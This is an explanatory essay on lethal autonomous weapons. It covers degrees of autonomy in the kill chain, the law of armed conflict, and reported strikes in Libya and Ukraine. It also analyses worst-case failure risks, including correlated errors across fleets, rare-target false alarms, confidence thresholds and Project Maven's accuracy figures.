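# Lethal autonomous weapons: worst-case failures and the limits of delegated targeting

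## What delegating targeting to a machine means

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Campaigners and newspapers often call them killer robots, though few look like robots. They include ship-mounted guns, missiles and small exploding drones. A drone whose crew picks every target by remote control is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced the aircraft. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, as Anews pointed out in November 2026. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), still have no agreed definition. The definition used here follows the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons.

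Armed forces want such weapons because they react quickly and can work without a radio link. An incoming missile may leave a ship's crew only a few seconds to respond. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals at the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets, but a drone without a control link avoids this jamming and does not reveal its operator's position, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains. However, no person looks at each target before the weapon strikes it.

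### Six steps, and who performs them

Suppose a brigade sends a drone against a howitzer it believes is hidden behind a tree line. A person or machine must search the area, detect an object that stands out from the trees, identify it as an enemy howitzer, decide to attack it, fire (or, with a one-way drone, dive into the target) and assess whether the gun still works. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Software can perform any of the six steps, and degrees of autonomy differ in which steps a person must perform and where a person can still intervene.

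The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may search for, detect and label an object, but it then waits for an operator's approval. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses that pause to distinguish semi-autonomous operation from other kinds. What happens after approval does not change the category. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost its radio link and guided itself the rest of the way into what was probably a Russian tank, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). The drone was semi-autonomous because an operator had picked the tank, even though nobody was steering the drone when it hit.

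A supervised autonomous weapon identifies, decides and fires without pausing, while a person watches and can stop it. In principle the person can do this at any moment, but Scharre notes that in practice they need time to see that something has gone wrong. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can watch and intervene in time, and the operator learns the result later.

| Step | Semi-autonomous | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
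|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Detect | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine may suggest, person confirms | Machine, with a person watching | Machine |
| Decide | Person | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Fire | Machine or person, after approval | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Assess | Person, often with sensor help | Machine or person | Machine, or a person afterwards |

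In military shorthand, the three columns are a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. Even in the last column, people decide beforehand whether to launch, over what area, for how long and against what kind of object.

The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how its users choose to run it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, gives the example of the American manufacturer Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril markets them with a supervising operator, and its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which makes the drones semi-autonomous when used this way.

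Delegated targeting predates recent AI. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles in their last seconds of flight, has an automatic mode that can carry out all six steps while a sailor stands ready to stop it. Crews of Patriot, the American ground-based air-defence missile system, can approve each launch or let the system engage under their supervision. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003. Israel's Harpy takes this delegation further. Troops fire it into an area where it can circle for up to nine hours, scanning for the emissions of air-defence radars and dropping onto any it finds, according to an article by James Vincent of *The Verge* that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Weapons that wait over an area like this are called loitering munitions.

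### Choosing a kind of target

The Harpy's crew choose an area and a kind of object, but not a particular radar. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the description inside such a weapon a "target profile", meaning a generalised approximation of a type of target. The weapon hits whatever first matches the profile, so the user does not pick the specific object or the exact time and place of the strike.

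Delegating targeting to a machine changes what the person who launches the weapon can know. An operator looking at a howitzer can see its position and perhaps its crew or a nearby house. A commander who sends out a drone to find "artillery" has to judge in advance every object in the area that might match, including objects that are not artillery and any that arrive after launch.

The US definitions leave the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage "specific target groups" that an operator selected, for instance a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security takes the word "particular" to rule out classes as broad as any armoured vehicle or any hostile soldier, though the Pentagon has not said how narrow the group must be. In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft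 saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At launch, the swarm is surely attacking the group that the commander approved. If it then spends an hour searching the area for single tanks, the commander has in effect chosen only a class of target and an area, without giving a new order.

### Written rules and trained models

The Harpy matches radar signals against criteria that engineers set. Another engineer can read such rules and work out what will satisfy them, though the rules may still be wrong. A child walking down the street, for example, would not meet the Harpy's criteria because, as the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent in an interview, a child does not carry a high-powered radar in a backpack.

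Writing rules for recognising a soldier or a truck in a camera image is much harder, so developers train a model instead. They show it thousands of images with labels such as "river" or "military truck" and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) explains that a system that derives its own rules from data can cope with situations its makers did not foresee, but for the same reason nobody can fully predict what it will do. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that the drone's computer compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. With such a system, a child in the street can match the target profile. Kallenborn cited a study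 in which changing a single pixel altered a vision system's output, but added that nobody knew how often such errors occur in real use.

Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore doesn't depend on whether its software is a trained model. The Harpy is autonomous, though it selects targets using criteria that people wrote. A drone that uses a trained model to stay locked on a tank after the operator has chosen it is semi-autonomous.

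Decision-support systems are different again, because they cannot carry out an attack. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, define them as model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers, and trace them back to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn from data; some sift satellite images and intercepted messages, and others rank possible targets. The best-known examples are Lavender and The Gospel, which, according to reports by +972 Magazine and the Guardian, generate and rank targets for Israeli officers to approve. The Israeli military disputes this and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Even in the journalists' account, a person makes the decision and a separate weapon carries out the strike. Someone who approves every target without checking has handed over most of the judgment, but because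 the software cannot attack anyone, the remedy is to change how people use its list.

### The three legal rules

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its rules matter most here, and the howitzer can illustrate all three if we now place it beside a farmhouse.

Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, so the commander may target the howitzer but not the farmhouse. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a family is in the house, the commander must weigh their likely deaths against the advantage of silencing one gun. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the facts turn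 out to be different. The commander might have to wait until the family has left, or abort because the supposed howitzer is a combine harvester.

Someone who launches a weapon at a class of targets has to apply the laws of war earlier and more broadly than someone who approves a single strike based on what is on the screen. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the law does not require human judgment at the moment of engagement, and that a commander can comply by confining the weapon to places where no civilians should be. The ICRC said in its 2021 statement that the way these weapons function makes the law harder to apply for the people who must apply it, and called for new binding limits.

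The two positions are closer than they sound, since the ICRC also wants to keep such weapons away from civilians. How well Nasu's solution works depends roughly on how empty of civilians the area is. It does less to protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects everywhere. Nasu acknowledges that image processing may fail to recognise a man who is unconscious or cannot drop his rifle.

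### Libya, 2020

Two paragraphs by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) describe the incident that journalists most often cite as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The panel described an offensive that Libya's UN-recognised government began in March 2020, with Turkish support, against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter carrying an explosive charge. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

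That describes what the weapons could do. The panel did not write that the link was off during any attack, and its "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a piloted aircraft made a given strike. Nor did it name anyone whom a Kargu-2 killed. *The Verge* quoted the panel as reporting "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces, but in the original those words refer to Pantsir air-defence systems, which are vehicles. Jack McDonald of King's College London observed that howitzers and rocket launchers were also firing in the same offensive, which makes it even harder to attribute any death to one weapon.

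The manufacturer's statements do little to settle whether the drone attacked on its own. STM advertised onboard machine-learning software that could respond to targets including people, but after the panel's report it denied that the drone had an autonomous strike capability (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*). Kallenborn read the panel as heavily implying that the machine-learning mode was in use. McDonald thought only that it could have been, and the panel's text supports no more than that. A Kargu-2 may have killed someone in Libya on its own, but the panel did not show that this happened.

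### Ukraine, to late 2026

Better evidence comes from Ukraine, where targeting is still usually semi-autonomous. Both armies routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which an operator designates a target and software keeps the weapon locked onto it for the final seconds. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, and that a human decides to use the technology. An official told AP (2026) in April that the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". The ministry claims more autonomy for air defence. Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian interceptor system handles 95% of engagement process autonomously* reports its claim that interceptors used against Russian Shahed attack drones automate up to 95% of an engagement. That figure means little without knowing whether the automated portion includes the decision to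 attack.

The best-documented strike in which software chose what to hit took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station, and one killed three civilians. According to Kramer, Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas in the wreckage they examined. The minicomputers were not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code listing what it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed the make of the module from photographs. The rest of the account depends on experts and officials of a country at war with Russia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians, though its reporters photographed modules from two others.

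Accounts also differ on how much the operators decided. Hindustan Times reports that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Kramer reports that they programmed in a particular petrol station and left the software to find the tanks, which is why Salon calls the strike a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting. If Kramer's account is right, a strict reader of the US definitions could call the drone semi-autonomous, with the software only refining its aim. Autonomous seems the more natural term, since the software picked the object and, if the investigators are right about the antennas, nobody could have called the drone off. But the drone missed and flew into a wall near people who were sheltering. The death therefore resulted from failed guidance after someone had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, not from the software mistaking the three for a target.

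The evidence for two other cases is weaker. Ukrainian analysts who took apart Russia's V2U drone, in use since early 2025, found a computer able to select targets, and variants from late that year lacked the equipment to communicate with an operator. These findings show the drone's purpose more clearly than what any individual drone did. The other case is a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, which became public only in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten quadcopters went out in a "Terminator mode" to destroy whatever they found. They sent back no video, but Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*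 that piloted drones later found two dead soldiers and a wrecked truck. If the story is true, these are the earliest known deaths of this kind, but its source sells drones and nobody saw the attack.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has also acknowledged strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that picks its own targets. He said in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that nobody had mass-produced it. So both sides have very probably used such weapons, in small numbers and often as tests. Salon found no reliable count and estimated that all drones with AI targeting or guidance, including semi-autonomous ones, make up a small share of the millions in use. There may never be a better count, because Kallenborn said a Kargu-2 attacking on its own looks exactly like one under manual control. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia could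 tell the difference because someone had left a computer unencrypted.

From here on, a worst case means severe harm that a plausible chain of events could produce, whatever its probability. The drones at Zaporizhzhia came in a group of about six. If several hundred such drones flew over a crowded district, all running the same faulty trained model, that would be a worst case even if the chance of it in any given year were small.

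## How much harm a failure can do before it is stopped

Scharre splits the risk of an autonomous weapon into two parts. The first is the probability that, in a given environment, the weapon does something its operators did not intend. The second, which he calls damage potential, is the harm the weapon can do from that moment until somebody corrects it or it stops working.

Scharre has a practical reason for separating the probability of a failure from the harm it can do. Engineers can reduce the probability with better software and more testing, but they cannot get it to zero, and a very low rate is hard to verify. Nor does a low rate indicate how long a failure will continue once it starts. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over an area with sixty Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.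 Over a million such chances, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean a hundred mistaken engagements. After each of the two real shootdowns, people could intervene. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* adds that the crews had physical access to the Patriot and could disable it. Scharre thinks the error behind the first shootdown could have recurred many times if nobody had been able to halt the system.

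An autonomous weapon could therefore fail less often than one under human control and still be more dangerous. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy distinguished the likelihood of failures from the harm they do, with its aim to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures". The 2023 version, which Scharre (2023) annotated, keeps the phrase.

### What sets the damage potential

Scharre names five factors that affect how much harm a failing autonomous weapon can do before it is stopped. The first is inherent hazard, which depends on what the weapon carries, what it attacks and where. A weapon carrying 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one carrying a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only radars. The other four are the rate at which the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long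 the failure goes uncorrected.

He gives no formula, but the factors fit together roughly like this:

D ≈ h × min(M, N, r × t)

Here h is the harm from one wrong strike, M the number of shots the weapon carries, N the number of objects within reach that it would mistake for targets, r its rate of attack, and t the time before someone stops it. The number of wrong strikes cannot exceed the smallest of M, N and rt.

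Suppose a drone carries eight missiles, fires one every ten minutes and has twenty objects within reach that resemble its target. If a supervisor needs half an hour to notice the problem and stop it, the drone makes three wrong strikes, compared with eight if nobody is supervising. Doubling its ammunition would double the harm without a supervisor but make no difference with one. Supervision only helps, however, if the supervisor can intervene before the weapon finishes firing. If the same drone could fire all eight missiles in a minute, a supervisor with a half-hour delay would prevent none of the strikes.

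### Four weapons with the same fault

Scharre compares four weapons for attacking radars, two real and two hypothetical, and assumes they all make the same recognition error. He describes the error only in general terms, but an example would be the seeker, the part of the weapon that finds the target, mistaking a civilian airport's radar for an enemy air-defence radar.

| Weapon | Time in the air | What a person approves | Wrong targets per launch |
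|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile (semi-autonomous) | About 4.5 minutes | A strike on one known or likely radar | At most one |
| Harpy (autonomous) | More than 2.5 hours | A search of an area | At most one |
| Radar-hunting drone that needs approval (semi-autonomous, hypothetical) | Long enough to search a wide area | Each strike | At most one per approval |
| Radar-hunting drone without approval (autonomous, hypothetical) | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | A search of an area | As many as it has missiles |

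The crew fires the HARM at a particular radar. The missile could hit the airport instead only if the airport were within the seeker's field of view during the short time the seeker is active. If the missile did hit the airport, the crew could choose not to fire another.

A Harpy has more than thirty times as long to come across the airport, and it searches a much wider area. (Vincent's article put its endurance at nine hours, which would widen the gap.) It still destroys only one object, because it destroys itself in the strike. The operators can stop launching Harpies once they learn of the error, but they may not be able to recall those already in the air. Twenty Harpies launched together could make twenty wrong strikes if the area holds that many lookalikes.

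The drone that needs approval can search as widely as a Harpy, but before each shot it sends an operator the target's position and perhaps a picture. The operator can refuse if the picture shows a passenger terminal, and a mistaken approval releases only one missile at one place, much as with a HARM. The drone that doesn't need approval attacks the airport and keeps searching, possibly over thousands of miles, until it has no missiles left.

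From this Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon always has a higher damage potential than an equivalent semi-autonomous one. The comparison supports him, but he assumes that the operator gets enough information to judge the target. If the screen shows only a symbol marked "enemy radar", the operator will probably approve the strike on the airport, and then the next one. Probability and damage potential are also more closely linked than his definitions suggest. The Harpy's seeker is no more likely than the HARM's to misread a given radar, but it encounters more radars, so a wrong strike on any one mission is more likely too. A commander can therefore reduce both the probability of a wrong strike and the damage potential by shortening the search.

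### When a whole fleet has the same flaw

Weapons of the same type run the same software, so whatever fools one of them will probably fool the others. Scharre therefore asks militaries to add up the damage that all the weapons of that type in operation at one time could do.

A common-mode failure is one in which a single cause makes several seemingly separate systems fail together. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where an earthquake cut the power supply and the tsunami it caused flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a military case from 2007, when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific and a software fault disabled their navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications. Scharre writes that all the onboard computers shut down. The date line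 was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Invented figures show how much a shared flaw matters. A commander sends out 1,000 autonomous weapons, each with a 1% chance of striking one wrong target. If their errors are independent, the mean number of wrong strikes is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Nearly every such operation would produce between 4 and 16 wrong strikes, and the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million.

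Now suppose that all 1,000 weapons share one flaw, and that each operation has a 1% chance of triggering it in all of them. The mean is still 10 wrong strikes per operation, but the standard deviation is about 99. On average, 99 operations in 100 produce no wrong strikes, and in the remaining one every weapon hits a wrong target.

The second fleet will also look safer for a long time. The first would almost certainly make some errors in its first operation, which the commander could investigate. The second has a 61% chance of completing fifty operations without a wrong strike (0.99^50), and the commander could learn little from that record about what happens when the flaw appears.

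Real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two weapons' errors, n the number of weapons and p the chance of error for each, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For the same 1,000 weapons this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Mean wrong strikes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
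| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of 0.1 would count as weak in most fields, yet here it multiplies the spread by ten.

It is unknown how strongly the errors of targeting models correlate in the field, but researchers have measured the effect in other software. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the theory that institutions all using one model make perfectly correlated errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a weaker correlation, about 0.68, between copies of the same language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) when they forecast events. Ten copies were equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. Because they tended to be right or wrong together, ten copies trading in a market did no better than one working alone. Forecasting is very different from recognising a howitzer, and these copies all answered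 the same questions, whereas weapons spread over a front encounter different things. A fault that depends on the date could affect every weapon at once, while one that depends on an unusual type of lorry would affect only the weapons that encounter that lorry.

The harm also depends on how quickly the weapons strike. If the 1,000 flawed weapons strike at an even pace over ten hours, and the commander can recall the rest after half an hour, they make 50 wrong strikes. If they all strike within five minutes, the recall comes too late to prevent any of the 1,000.

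### Would people make the same mistake together?

Scharre argues that people protect against this kind of failure because they differ from one another. He concedes that one person's mistake can kill many, but says thousands of people across a battlefield are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) tested whether people and image-recognition networks misclassify the same pictures. Some overlap occurs by chance. Two observers who are each right on 75% of pictures will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of them, even if their errors are unrelated. The paper therefore measured overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 0 when errors overlap no more than chance would produce and 1 when they fall on exactly the same pictures.

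On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people scored 0.33, two differently designed networks scored 0.71, and a network paired with a person scored about 0.07. So people vary more than these networks did, but their errors are far from independent. Treating the scores as correlations in the earlier formula gives a standard deviation of about 57 wrong strikes for 1,000 people and 84 for 1,000 networks, against 3 for independent errors. These estimates are rough, because they rely on old networks and a laboratory task, and they assume that all 1,000 are looking at the same scene. But they suggest that much of the protection Scharre describes comes from people being in different places with different information, and less from differences in how they think.

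People also share errors even when they have time to think and cannot talk to each other. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same program, which decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that, across a million test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than independent errors would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to similar training, which leads people to make similar mistakes in the same hard places.

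Soldiers often share intelligence as well as training, so one error can mislead many of them. In April 1999 an American F-15E crew over Serbia launched a weapon at coordinates that their operations centre had given them for a mobile radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the image from the weapon's nose camera cleared enough to show what looked like a church steeple, and the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Scharre tells the story to show the value of a person who can abort an attack, but any number of crews with the same coordinates and no camera would have hit the church. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer at the North American air-defence command led officers there to believe at first that a Soviet attack was under way. They learned otherwise from a separate source of information, the early-warning radars.

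Orders can have the same effect. Scharre replies that people can ignore an order that makes no sense, such as a radio message telling them to attack their own side. But an order to treat every vehicle on a certain road as hostile would sound reasonable to most units, even if the intelligence behind it was wrong.

The machine itself can also be the shared source of error. Before the first Patriot shootdown in 2003, the operator accepted the system's false identification and approved the launch. The Army's investigation criticised the whole Patriot community's culture of "trusting the system without question". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping in general. If that is even partly true, a thousand operators approving one model's suggestions will repeat many of its errors.

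In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, though all six crew members ejected, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Janes called it a "massed friendly fire incident". Either separate crews made the same mistake at nearly the same time, or a single crew made it three times before anyone stopped it. It is unclear whether a shared radar picture or an automated label misled whoever fired.

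Scharre's claim therefore holds best for people who can see the target for themselves and have time to look. The very low score between people and networks supports this, because a person who examines the picture will tend to make mistakes on different pictures than the machine does. The score is little evidence of how a person who sees only the machine's label would perform.

### Mixed fleets and staggered updates

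An armed force can give its machines variety too, by buying weapons that run different programs. Suppose the commander divides the 1,000 weapons equally among four independently developed programs, each with its own flaw that has a 1% chance of being triggered. The average is still 10 wrong strikes. The chance that all 1,000 weapons fail together drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, but the chance that at least one group fails rises to almost 4%. The commander has traded a rare total failure for a more frequent partial one of 250 wrong strikes, which is still a disaster.

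That assumes the four programs fail independently. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which write software from a description. They tested 48 versions, written in three programming languages using several companies' models. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million test cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many versions contained the same mistake about how to fit a circle around three points.

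Ron and colleagues still found a benefit from variety. When three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. More than half of the 387 came from a single very bad version, so the average somewhat overstates the benefit. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, because voting overruled errors that only one version made. It could not remove an error that two of the three shared. A weapon could run such a vote internally before it fires, but in a mixed fleet each weapon acts on its own program and no vote overrules it.

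Systems from different suppliers may also be less varied than they appear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models share errors, especially when they are large or come from the same company, and warned that using several is "not a panacea". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models share more errors as they become more capable. Both concern language models, but target-recognition software from two makers could also share errors if both train it on the same pictures of Russian tanks.

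Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that using one algorithm for all decisions of a type, such as hiring or lending, is less of a problem than critics suppose. One can make a similar case for weapons. A force that uses one program can concentrate its testing and fix a fault everywhere at once, and one good program may be better than a mixture of one good and three mediocre ones. But the case for uniformity is weaker where many weapons may fire before anyone learns of a fault, because nobody can undo a strike the way a bank can reopen a loan application.

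Staggering software updates costs less than keeping a mixed fleet. If a force updates fifty weapons and watches them for a few weeks before updating the rest, a flaw introduced by the update can affect only those fifty during that time. The other weapons meanwhile keep any fault the update was meant to fix. Staggering also doesn't protect against an old flaw that all the weapons share, or against conditions that the first fifty never meet. The Air Force could have updated its F-22s one at a time over a year and still had all eight fail at the International Date Line, if none had flown that far before. Sending one jet across first would have done more to limit the failure.

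## Mistaking civilians or friendly forces for targets

A drone searching for a howitzer behind a tree line starts with a camera image, which is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A trained model draws boxes around objects in the image and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "howitzer, 0.92". The drone may attack only if the score meets a threshold that somebody set beforehand, so it could attack this object if the threshold were 0.9 but would fly on if it were 0.95. Other software tracks the box from image to image and calculates where the object is on the ground.

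An attack can hit the wrong people even when the target has been correctly identified. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that American troops in Afghanistan in 2001 called in a strike with a device whose battery then ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. Old records are another danger. Inside Story mentions reports that American databases may have been out of date when the United States bombed a school in Iran in February 2026.

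Video also gives a model many chances to be wrong. At 30 images a second, a model that mislabels one image in 10,000 raises a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. Designers can require the same label in, say, ten consecutive images before the weapon acts. That removes brief errors but not persistent ones, since a rock that looks like a truck in one image will usually look like a truck in the next nine.

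### What a confidence score measures

Suppose a simple model knows three labels: howitzer, truck and building. It computes a raw score z for each label and then converts the three into shares that add up to 1, usually with the formula

share of a label = e^z ÷ (sum of e^z over all labels)

Suppose a drone flies over a combine harvester and its model gives raw scores of 6 for howitzer, 2 for truck and 1 for building. Exponentiating these scores gives 403, 7.4 and 2.7, so the share for howitzer is 403 ÷ (403 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 0.98. The harvester gets a near-certain label because it looks much more like a howitzer than like a truck or a building. Designers can add a "none of these" label or score each label separately, but the model still has to learn what "none of these" looks like from its training pictures.

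Engineers can check whether a model's confidence scores match its accuracy by collecting the objects that scored about 0.9 and counting how many were labeled correctly. If nine in ten were, the model is well calibrated, at least for pictures like those tested.

### When real targets are rare

A district contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. A model labels 95% of the military vehicles correctly and 95% of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 95 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so 84% of the 590 vehicles it flags are civilian. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, and a model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

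In general, if p is the share of objects that are real targets, s the share of targets the model flags and f the share of everything else it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = sp ÷ [sp + f(1 − p)]

When p is very small, f must be even smaller, or false alarms will outnumber real ones. The user can lower f by raising the threshold, but this also lowers s. The table shows this trade-off for the same 10,000 vehicles. It assumes that the scores of military and civilian vehicles follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 95% above.

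| Threshold | Military vehicles found | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 1 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Medium | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| High | 58 | 42 | 10 | 85% |
| Very high | 33 | 67 | 1 | 97% |

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and the right one depends on how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed target. If C is the harm of wrongly attacking a vehicle and M the harm of letting a military one go, attacking makes sense only when the probability that the vehicle is military exceeds C ÷ (C + M). For a commander who considers a wrongful attack 99 times as bad as a miss, that threshold is 99%, and the drone in this example could then attack only about 13 of the 100 military vehicles. A commander who must stop a convoy tonight may well choose a lower threshold. Inside Story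 rightly attributes the settings on such weapons to their human designers and users.

A threshold that works in one district can fail in another where military vehicles are rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the "high" setting would flag about 6 of them along with 10 civilian ones, so most of the flagged vehicles would be civilian.

A second sensor can reduce these mistakes. If the drone attacks only when a camera and a radar both flag a vehicle, and each is 95% accurate as before and their errors are unrelated, it finds 90 military vehicles and flags about 25 civilian ones instead of 495. But the errors will often be related. A camera and a heat sensor could both misidentify a civilian lorry of the same make as the army's.

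Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, shows how many false alarms automated detection can produce. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book about the programme, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after the United States began using it to help Ukraine. At that rate, it would make 1,000 incorrect detections over 100 square kilometres. If that area held fifty tanks and Maven found them all, about 95% of its detections would still be wrong. People sort through Maven's detections before anyone fires, but an autonomous weapon would attack without that check.

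### New terrain, weather and wreckage

A model learns what a truck looks like against the backgrounds in its training pictures. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the conditions in use distribution shift. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

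Small differences between the training footage and the place of deployment matter too. Maven's developers trained their first algorithms on thousands of hours of Middle Eastern drone video, then deployed them in another part of the same region. General Jack Shanahan, who directed the programme, said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) that the new place might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that weren't in the training video.

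The confidence score may not reveal that a system is mistaking civilian vehicles for targets, because those vehicles score above the threshold just as real targets do. At the table's "high" threshold, if snow made every civilian vehicle look slightly more military, raising its score by one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the number of civilian vehicles flagged would rise from 10 to about 180. A commander who expected about 70 alarms and got 240 would have reason to stop, so the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes a little too far in concluding that neither the operator nor the system can flag such failures in real time. But a lone drone that attacks the first vehicle above its threshold would give no such warning. Engineers can add software that measures how far an image differs from the training pictures, though somebody has to set a threshold for that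 as well.

Retraining can repair much of the damage, but it takes time and people. During the first trial, Maven's team updated its algorithm six times in about eight days, while analysts corrected the labels. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans asked technology companies to retrain algorithms overnight, using pictures of the tank column heading for Kyiv, as Bateman and Manson recount in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026). A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. A drone without a radio link cannot receive corrections in flight, and if it hits a bus, nobody can fix the fault in other drones until the mistake is discovered. Such weapons are therefore likely to be least reliable in the first days of a campaign in a new place.

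### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

Public debate about targeting software leans heavily on a few percentages from Project Maven. They come from different places, years and kinds of test.

| Date | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | People, cars and buildings in drone video, Middle East | About 60% correct, then about 80% a week later |
| 2017 or soon after | Drone video, Somalia | More than half of detections wrong |
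| No year given | Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70% success, then 30% |
| 2024 | Tanks in good weather, then in snow | About 60% correct, then 30% |
| After February 2022 | Ukraine | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre |

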